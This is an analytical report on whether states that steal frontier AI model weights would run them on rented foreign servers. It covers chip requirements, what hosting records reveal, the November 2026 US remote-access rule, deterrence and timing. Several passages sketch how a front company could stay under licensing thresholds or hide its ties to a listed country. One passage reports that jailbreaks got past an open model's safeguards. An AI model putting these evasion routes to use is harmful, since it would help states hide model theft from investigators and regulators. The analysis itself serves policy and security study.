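# Counterintelligence risks of running stolen AI models on foreign servers

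## What a thief needs to run a stolen AI model

A state that copies the files of a leading American AI model needs many specialised, expensive chips to run it. If this thief state has too few at home, it can rent them in a third country. The model then runs in a building that someone else owns, under the laws of a host government that may be on good terms with the victim state, where the company that lost the model is based. This makes counterintelligence, the work of protecting a state's secrets and operations from other states' spies, a concern for the thief state. The operation is exposed if an outsider learns that the stolen model is running there, who is running it, or what for.

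One argument is that the risk of exposure is serious enough to keep states from renting servers abroad. This is hard to test because nobody has publicly documented a state running a stolen frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) on foreign servers. Most of the evidence comes from comparable cases, such as break-ins at companies that host AI models for others. How much an outsider could find depends first on what the thief has to put on the rented machines.

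### Weights, inference and compute

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Both training and inference require processing power, called compute, which in practice means AI chips, also known as accelerators or GPUs.

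Training a model costs far more than running it, which is called inference. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and, according to RAND, then needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND's list of requirements looks incomplete for the models of 2026.

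### How many chips one copy takes

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the weights of today's leading models probably total several terabytes, which makes smuggling them out "non-trivial but possible". The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so the best public comparison is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for public download in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights and trails the best closed models of that summer, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

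K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, a common precision. K3 stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, which brings the total down to about 1.4 terabytes. Some parts keep a higher precision, and the cloud provider Lambda lists the file at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

To run K3, a thief needs enough chips to hold all its weights in their fast memory at once. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 blocks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for any given token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, since the next token may need different experts. AMD calculates that on a server with eight of its MI355X chips, the weights take up about 191 gibibytes on each chip, and a million-token conversation needs roughly 15 gigabytes more. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which makes a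 popular open-source program for running models, says that K3 "can barely fit" in an eight-chip NVIDIA B300 server and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Eight B200s, with at most 192 gigabytes each, have 1.54 terabytes of memory in total, slightly less than the file alone requires.

Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them. Whether an operator needs eight or 64 depends mostly on how many people or AI agents use the model at the same time. Each conversation takes up its own memory, and a server that the weights nearly fill has little left for conversations. vLLM's deployment recipe, *Kimi K3*, sets eight chips as the minimum and recommends several servers for production traffic. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* recipes use 16 to 48 chips. The largest keeps three full copies of the model, two for reading prompts and one for writing answers.

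| Hardware | Published layout for Kimi K3 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD MI355X | 8 chips | AMD |
| NVIDIA B300 | 8 chips, barely | vLLM |
| NVIDIA B200 | 16 chips | vLLM |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 16 chips | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA H200 | 32 chips | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 48 chips | NVIDIA |
| Any, with fast links | 64 or more | Moonshot AI |

Even 64 chips is a small purchase for a state. An intelligence service that wants a few dozen analysts to query a stolen model could run it on a few racks in its own building. The hardware does not have to be American either. A separate guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3* for Huawei's Ascend chips, shows how to run the full model on four Huawei servers. A state runs short of chips when it wants thousands of agents looking for software flaws or doing research around the clock. A hundred installations of the size Moonshot recommends would take 6,400 chips.

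Few states have the spare computing power to run a stolen model on a large scale. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), two countries, in practice the United States and China, have about 90 percent of the compute used to develop and run frontier systems. In a brief forum post, *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. If he is right, such a state would run the model for its own work, including the work it most wants to keep secret.

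### Software and engineers

To run a model, a program must load the weights, split them across the chips and feed them requests. Open-source programs do this well for familiar designs, but K3's design was unfamiliar. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes an architecture that departs from convention "in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". For instance, most of K3's layers keep a running summary of the conversation and overwrite it with every token, whereas an ordinary model keeps a growing record that the software can reuse. vLLM's developers had to redesign its memory management to handle this, with code and help from Moonshot.

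Even with published weights and public instructions, one user had trouble running K3 on NVIDIA's H200 chips. The user reported on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that the software put 130 gigabytes of weights on each chip, while a rival program needed about 103. That left room for only about 22,000 tokens of conversation, which the user called unusable. A recommended setting worked only on newer chips, and another layout loaded and then crashed.

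A thief with the weights of a closed model has no instructions for running it and cannot ask the developer for help, but an intruder who got deep enough to copy the weights may well have copied the serving code too. Thieves also need fewer scarce engineers as AI becomes able to do more of this work. Moonshot AI reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization, which is the tuning of the low-level programs that run on the chips. For a capable state, setting up the software would probably add weeks of delay and let a few more people in on the secret, but it is unlikely to stop the operation.

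### Theft and distillation

News coverage often uses "stealing a model" to mean distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a great many questions through the rival's ordinary paid service and trains its own model on the answers. The rival's weights never leave the rival's servers. As Toner told the Senate, distillation cannot take a model wholesale. It speeds up some stages of building another one, and a foreign server running the resulting model holds no stolen file for anyone to find.

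Distillation is also far better documented. In September 2026, the NSA (the US agency that intercepts foreign communications), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of it. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Five months earlier, Toner had found it unclear from public information how much distillation helped, and thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up.

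Moonshot is one of the six, and the agencies write that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. If so, K3 gives an idea of what a state can have without stealing weights, and the gap between K3 and the closed models is roughly what theft would add. That gap was wide in offensive hacking in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test with 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers ran the closed models without their outer safeguards, as a thief would.

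### The public record of weight theft

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The clear case was a Meta model in 2023, and the arguable one was a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND did not attribute either leak to a state.

Thieves have taken other things from AI companies. Toner lists a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications, in which the attacker took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google employee, of stealing confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American developers. None of these thefts is publicly known to have included the weights of a frontier model.

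The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, recorded no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft by a state has become public in the year since.

The lack of publicly known thefts is what one would expect if none had happened, but also if a few had succeeded. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists from industry, government and civil society, who consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. The paper also warns that publicly disclosed attacks are only a fraction of the total, particularly for targets this valuable. Some of its authors work for a company that sells AI security, a conflict of interest that they disclose. But the warning holds without relying on their word, because a state that stole a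 model would have every reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovered the theft might keep quiet too, if only to protect an investigation.

### Who takes part in a rental

Renting chips can involve half a dozen parties, though one company may fill several of the roles. The chips' owner may be a leasing firm that never handles them. A data center operator supplies the building, power and guards, and controls physical access to the machines. The cloud provider runs the software that divides the machines among customers. A reseller may buy capacity in bulk and sell it on, sometimes from another country. The customer signs the contract, and if a state stole the model, the customer would presumably be a front company. The host government has power over all of them through its police, courts and spies.

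How much the provider can see depends on the kind of rental. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, offers a managed service that can run K3. The customer uploads the weights to CoreWeave's storage and chooses a type of chip, and CoreWeave handles the deployment. A thief who rented this way would be giving the provider the stolen file. Renting bare machines and installing everything oneself gives the provider's staff less access. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that encrypts data even while the chips process it, is meant to shut them out, but the machines are still in someone else's building.

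Customers cannot always tell how many companies they depend on. In October 2026 criminals broke into a cloud provider that hosted development machines for Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders then got into Fireworks' own machines and ran programs on them. It was Fireworks' second breach that month. The software company Notion then announced that the breaches had affected some of its customers, who had signed up with neither Fireworks nor its provider.

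### What a running server gives away

The weights are the most obvious thing to find. They sit in the chips' memory while the model runs, and usually on a disk nearby. Anyone who copies them can run the model too. The developer could compare such a copy with the original to confirm the theft and identify the stolen version, which would show roughly when the thief took it.

Prompts and outputs reveal what the thief is using the model for. A prompt that asks for a way into a particular ministry's email system names the target, and a pasted document shows what the thief has already collected. Hosting companies have leaked prompts before. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three hosting firms. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many such firms, then removed 125 of their endpoints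 (the addresses that take requests) from its list of endpoints that qualify as keeping no data. In *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos planted traceable links and passwords in about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Outsiders opened the links and used the passwords.

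A state may also train the stolen model further on its own material, to teach it a language or an agency's way of writing reports. An outsider who saw that training data would learn what material the state holds and what it wants the model to do well. The thieves in the second Fireworks breach took datasets, among other things.

Login and traffic records show when people connect, from which network addresses, and how much they use the model. Working hours alone can suggest a time zone. These patterns are informative even when nobody can read the contents. For example, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advise AI companies to detect distillation by looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. A cloud provider can see similar patterns in its own customers' activity.

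Payment and identity records point to the front company behind the server, its directors and its bank, and possibly to other operations the front has paid for. Fireworks lost invoices and payment history, along with "secrets", the digital keys that let a person or program into an account. An outsider doesn't need access to the chips to get these records. Even a reseller that has never seen the weights has the customer's name and bank details on file.

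## Why a state might rent computing power abroad

A state that steals a closed model has limited time to exploit it, because the weights lose value once an equally good model is free to download. Buying chips, housing them and connecting them to power could use up much of that time. If the state rents instead, it can start as soon as a provider has machines available and the state's engineers have the software working. Renting saves little time when the state needs a single server, but much more when it needs several thousand chips.

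### What renting offers

A state can rent hardware abroad that it may be unable to buy. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026, a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has let sellers seek case-by-case approval for somewhat weaker chips, such as NVIDIA's H200. Data centers outside China rent out newer B200s, and K3 needs only half as many B200s as H200s. This advantage is modest, because a state can run the same model on a larger number of older chips.

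A state that rents computing power also doesn't need to smuggle chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. The US Justice Department had broken it up by December 2025. Smuggling depends on sellers, shippers and forged documents, any of which can lead investigators to the buyer. But a smuggling case is less damaging than a raid on a rented server, because it reveals that a state wanted American chips, which everyone already assumes, while the raid could reveal that the state has stolen a model.

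A government could easily afford to rent the chips. The largest deal named in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) is from December 2025, when the Chinese company Tencent paid $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. At that rate, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost about $5 million for the whole contract. A small customer would probably pay more per chip, but it could stop paying when the work was done. A hacking campaign might need thousands of AI agents for a month and very few afterwards, and a state that bought enough chips for the busiest month would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year.

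Renting abroad also provides cover, because Chinese companies rent so much computing power there, mostly for ordinary commercial work, that one more customer with 64 chips would attract little attention. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means to do so. According to Tan, customers can also get around controls by using anonymous shell companies to hide the real owner, using virtual private networks to hide where users connect from, and spreading a large job over several data centers. Tan is describing companies that train models, but a thief's front company could use the same methods.

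Renting also puts some distance between the operation and the state. If agents running on a server in Malaysia attack a foreign ministry, the ministry's logs show traffic from a commercial data center, and an investigator who traces the server finds a front company first. A rented machine also keeps the stolen software, which the thief's own engineers may not fully trust, off government networks. But distance is a weak reason to rent AI chips abroad, because the thief can get most of these benefits by running the model at home and routing the attacks through a few cheap rented servers abroad that hold no part of it.

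### How much Chinese companies already rent

Tencent rented computing power from Datasection, a Japanese company, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a data center in Indonesia. Tan reports that INF Tech was training AI systems for finance and science, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, sells Chinese customers computing power from the same region.

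Tan expects Southeast Asia's fast-growing data center market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, with much of the computing power going to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. These long reservations make it harder to find thousands of available chips at short notice, which somewhat weakens the argument about speed. A tenant who needs only 64 chips could more easily sublet them from someone with spare capacity.

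Some customers have gone to a lot of trouble to use foreign chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases and loaded it onto servers their employer had rented there. K3's weights take up about a fiftieth of that space, so a courier could carry a stolen model to a rented server on one drive, and nobody watching the network would see a large upload. The courier would still have to cross a border and get into the building.

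Other companies bought the chips and kept them abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. It suggests that these purchases could explain a 366 percent jump in AI chip shipments to Malaysia in 2025, when the authorities began to crack down on smuggling. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that such sales need a license wherever the subsidiary is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dates from November 2023, but a later policy change had left its status ambiguous. The guidance does not affect chips already in place. A state that stole a model and could run it on a friendly subsidiary's machines would not have to worry about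 a foreign chip owner, but the machines would still be on the host government's territory.

Renting, by contrast, was lawful. A company that needed a license to ship a chip to Shanghai could let someone there use a chip in Jakarta without a license. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. The bureau took the same position in 2014.

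Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks the most likely reason they have mostly preferred other countries is that the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence within its own borders, though Tan has no direct evidence for this. If Tan is right, these companies already take American spying into account, and they respond by choosing a different country rather than staying at home. They also had little to hide. The INF Tech rental that the press uncovered was legal, and a state caught running stolen weights would lose far more.

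At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. This is the closest the public record comes to a state renting computing power for itself. Tan does not suggest that any of them had a stolen model, but their attempts show that organizations close to the Chinese state were willing to try foreign clouds, at least for work whose discovery they could tolerate.

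A thief would have a fair number of countries to choose from. Gomes cites 2024 research by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (groups of data centers that a provider sells as one location) in 39 countries. Thirty of those countries had regions with GPUs. The United States and China had 49 of these regions, and the other 28 countries had 52.

### The American rule of November 2026

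The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the law on renting computing power with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, before the public had a chance to comment. Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain entities. These are entities with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a "Group D:5" country. Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, and it included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea when Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the export rules of January 2025.

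The license requirement applies to the chips, so a rental is still not an export in itself. But if a data center begins supplying Chinese customers with a significant volume of computing power after its chips have arrived, the owner or operator must then get a license. The bureau decides applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. The total covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If linked data centers were counted separately, an operator could split a large training job among neighboring buildings and keep each under the limit.

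Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt because the bureau reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A front company could use this exemption by posing as an online shop, which would have a believable reason to rent a few hundred AI chips. But the operator would have to accept the story, and the rule requires data centers to check their customers thoroughly, including for indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

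Data centers that were already supplying a significant volume to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". These would limit the operator's supply of new chips, so an operator that plans to expand will take the threat seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants might not.

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments, monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Over time, this will probably put more of Southeast Asia's new chips in the hands of American companies, which are about the worst providers for a state running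 a stolen American model to rent from.

Finally, the rule repeals 4E091, an export classification for model weights. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, and it covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government never enforced it. The repeal makes little difference to a state that steals weights, because such a state would not have applied for an export license. It matters more to the companies whose services the state uses. A cloud provider that found such weights on its machines would have had reason to seek legal advice about a specific export violation, and the repeal removes this particular reason.

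The rule still does not cover data centers inside the United States, because a sale between American companies within the country is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate, would let the bureau regulate rentals there too. A thief would gain little from this gap, since it would have to run the stolen model inside the victim state.

### What fits under the threshold

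A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The result at 16 bits is nearly the same, because the chip is half as fast on numbers twice as long. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 36,000. NVIDIA also advertises speeds twice as high, which rely on skipping zeros in the data, but these don't count under the export rules. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory.

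The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. The table compares it with the K3 layouts and the rentals Tan describes, counting INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s.

| Deployment | Chips | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K3 on H200s, NVIDIA's layout | 32 | 0.5 million | 4% |
| K3 on B200s, vLLM's layout | 16 | 0.6 million | 5% |
| K3 at Moonshot's recommended size, on B200s | 64 | 2.3 million | 19% |
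| Five installations of that size | 320 | 11.5 million | 96% |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 times |
| A hundred installations of 64 B200s | 6,400 | 230 million | 19 times |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 times |

A state could thus run five full-sized installations of a model like K3 in one foreign data center without reaching the threshold. The bureau writes that its rule prevents the use of chips at a level "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. This is wrong about running them, or at least true only of running them on a large scale, but it is fair about training. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are seven times the threshold, and Tan considers them enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

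This assumes that the data center has no other customers from the listed countries, because it is unclear whether the rule adds together the computing power of all such customers. The bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Wiley Rein describes the threshold as applying to a single entity. Morrison Foerster uses the plural and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest. That advice makes most sense if the customers are counted together. The firm lists how computing power is added up as one of the main subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

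Where a thief would hide depends on whether each customer has its own allowance or all customers share one. If each has its own, a small front company can rent from a data center full of Chinese tenants and look like one of them. If the allowance is shared, those tenants may have already used it up, in which case the operator will need a license and will have to examine every customer. The thief would then do better in a data center with few Chinese customers, though it would stand out more there. It could also use a front company with no visible link to a listed country, which would not count against the allowance as long as the link stayed hidden.

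Small-scale inference is also easier to spread across sites than training. The chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, so they usually need to be close together or on very fast links, but copies of a finished model can run independently. A state that wanted a hundred installations could put five in each of twenty unconnected data centers and stay below the threshold for the license requirement in all of them. However, it would need twenty contracts, and staff at any of the twenty sites might notice something odd and discover the operation.

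The rule therefore affects a single installation mainly through the questions that operators must now ask. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), reports that overseas data centers serving companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users. The front company needs a more convincing cover story than it did in October, and it leaves more paperwork. If large Chinese tenants leave after February, it will also have fewer similar customers around it.

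### Chips at home

China has the least need to rent. According to Epoch AI figures for 2025 that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has about 15 percent. China's share is far more than an intelligence service needs for one model. A Chinese agency would not need American hardware either, since a model of K3's size can run on Huawei's chips.

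China lacks spare capacity. Tan reports that Chinese providers face a severe near-term shortage of domestic AI chips to export. The government has nonetheless pushed companies toward domestic chips, and it responded without enthusiasm when Washington offered H200s. A Chinese agency that wanted 6,400 chips for a stolen model would have to take them from other users, most likely a company trying to catch up with American developers. Renting abroad would avoid this. But a government that can tell its companies which chips to buy can presumably also requisition some. It could then keep the stolen model at home and move the companies' ordinary work to foreign data centers. Ordinary work such as INF Tech's financial models would be much safer in Indonesia than stolen weights would.

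Reliable public counts of AI chips in Russia, Iran and North Korea are scarce, but Epoch AI's shares set a rough ceiling. All three countries fall within the remaining tenth, which also covers all of Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states. A secret military cluster might not appear in these figures, but one large enough to change them substantially would be hard to build under export controls.

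These governments could probably still build a small installation at home. Even if the smuggling network that the Justice Department broke up charged as much as $50,000 per chip, its $160 million in sales over about eight months would have amounted to 3,200 chips, enough for fifty installations of 64. H100s and H200s are less powerful than B200s, so each installation would do less work, but any of these governments could plausibly obtain a few dozen of the chips.

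Falling costs will help a state that has stolen a model only a little. Gomes cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, while hardware costs fell by only about 30 percent a year. Much of the drop in price came from newer, smaller models that matched GPT-3.5, which doesn't help a thief because the stolen weights stay the same size. The thief must wait for cheaper chips and better software while the model goes out of date.

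A state has the strongest reason to rent computing power abroad if it has few chips and wants to run many copies of a stolen model soon. It could also ask China for capacity, if China had any to spare, but it would then be running the model on the machines of a government that would want its own copy.

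## The argument that fear of exposure deters

A state with few chips of its own has good reasons to rent, but it may still decide that renting abroad is too dangerous. The argument that it will runs as follows:

1. Running a stolen model on rented servers abroad creates a real chance of exposure.
2. Outsiders who came across the model could recognize it as the stolen one.
3. Exposure would cost the thief state more than it gains by renting, even after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.
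4. The thief state knows this.
5. It therefore runs the model at home or does not run it at all.

Very little published work addresses this exact question, so support for each step of the argument has to come from writing on weight theft, espionage and cyber conflict. The closest thing to a theory of deterrence between AI powers is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), in which a state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. The theory concerns what states dare to build and does not cover where a thief would dare to run a stolen model.

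Law and technology determine whether outsiders can find the model and recognize it, for instance by a secret passphrase that its developer trained into it. The rest of the argument is about how the thief weighs the risk of exposure. The thief should count only the risk that renting foreign servers adds, because a stolen model can also be exposed at home, through a defector or a hacked network.

### Deterrence, prevention and delay

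Deterrence here means that a state that has stolen a model could rent servers to run it and would benefit from doing so, but decides not to because it fears exposure. If the state can't rent servers because every provider turns its front company away, that is prevention. The American rule of November 2026 works mainly by prevention, since it restricts which data centers can get chips and makes their operators check customers. If the state spends two months building a better cover story and then rents anyway, the fear of exposure has only delayed it. That can still matter, since a two-month delay takes away a third of an advantage that lasts six months.

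A state that is deterred from renting foreign servers may still be able to use the stolen model. A Chinese agency could run it at home on Huawei chips, so deterring the agency from renting would gain the victim state little. A state with hardly any chips of its own would have to give up most of what it hoped to do with the model. In either case, outsiders would struggle to tell whether deterrence had worked, because a thief that holds back leaves the same public record as a state that never stole anything.

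### What exposure would cost

Exposure would most obviously harm the thief diplomatically. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, partly because their foreign relations would suffer if the world knew they had stolen a frontier model from the United States. A police raid on a rented server could reveal the same theft. It would also embarrass the thief in front of the host government, whose territory it had used without asking.

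Past cases suggest that states can often withstand the consequences of exposure. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission that the 2015 meeting between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had raised hopes that China might give up hacking for commercial gain. Lohn now hears less optimism about such restraint. When the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, the accusation alone seems to have done China little harm. Two months later, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was still recommending that the United States penalize "illicit extraction". Weight theft would probably provoke a stronger reaction, because breaking into a company and copying its files is clearly a crime, whereas Lohn considers it uncertain whether US law prohibits distillation.

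Exposure would also lead the victim's laboratories to tighten their security. Banerjee suggests that attackers might therefore have only "one chance" to steal a model, but adds that he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the latter view some support, citing research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A laboratory that knew its weights had been stolen would still look for the thief's way in and close it. This would most hurt a thief with lasting access, because models go out of date within months and being able to return for each new one is worth more than any single copy.

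The thief could also lose its sources. Once investigators had used the stolen version to date the theft, they could check which employees and systems had access at the time. An insider might go to prison. If the thief broke in through an unknown software flaw, the software's maker would fix it for everyone, which could end unrelated spying operations that relied on the same flaw.

This danger is greatest for models that the developer has not released, since fewer people can reach them. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that these are also the models most worth stealing, and predicts that they will have the most advanced abilities in software engineering and scientific research. Lohn similarly argues that China would have to steal Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release at the time,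 to find out what the model could do.

Finally, the thief would lose exclusivity. A developer that knew which model the thief had could use the same model to find software flaws and get them fixed before the thief exploited them. Banerjee assumes that a company whose unreleased model was stolen and offered to the public would release its own best model in response. If it did the same after finding a copy on a rented server, the thief would lose its advantage over every other state.

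These costs depend on who finds the model and what they do next. An intelligence service might tell nobody and keep reading the prompts. The thief would then avoid a diplomatic crisis but unknowingly reveal its targets for months. A careful spy agency might fear this more than a public accusation.

### How fast a stolen model loses its value

The weights are worth stealing only for what they add to the best model the thief could otherwise use. For most states, that is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

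The lag is longer in hacking, which is probably what an intelligence service would care about most. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates it at six to seven months based on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

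Even a large lead can disappear quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated break-in with 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged step 28.5. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, has since matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, so a hacking model stolen on its release day in June would have kept its lead for about five months.

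Stealing a model also lets a state run it without the developer's safeguards, but states can increasingly do the same with open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of other open-weight models.

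A thief's lead could last longer than most of these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to what a user would notice. Second, most of these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's release, and a thief that took the model during internal testing would have it before then.

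*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which developers stop training larger models and instead get better answers by having the same models do far more computing for each question. Stolen weights would then be worth less. The thief would save only the cost of training, which the paper estimates halves about every six months for a model of fixed ability, and would still have to pay for the computing behind every answer. A state with few chips would have to rent more of them for a smaller advantage.

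### When to use a secret capability

A state that expects its advantage to fade must decide whether to use it now or wait. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) provides a formula for this decision, designed for a state that knows of a hidden flaw in an enemy's computers. The enemy may notice the flaw and fix it once the state uses it, but if the state waits for a more important occasion, someone may fix the flaw in the meantime.

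They call the secret capability a resource. Its owner knows what is at stake this year, written s, but not what will be at stake next year. It chooses a threshold, T, and uses the resource only when the stakes are at least that high. Two probabilities describe the resource. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now, and Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does not. The value of the resource, V, is then:

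V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. Axelrod and Iliev set the discount rate, w, at 0.9, so next year's gains count for less than this year's. The first half of the formula covers years in which the owner uses the resource, collects the gain and has probability S of keeping the resource. The second half covers years in which the owner waits, gains nothing and has probability P of keeping it.

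Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with a die, so each year's stakes are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. They assume that using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year. If Persistence is only 10 percent, the owner should use the resource immediately, even for a 1, because it will probably be useless next year. If Persistence is 100 percent, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. Greater Stealth lowers the stakes at which the owner should act, because an owner that can keep using the resource has less reason to save it.

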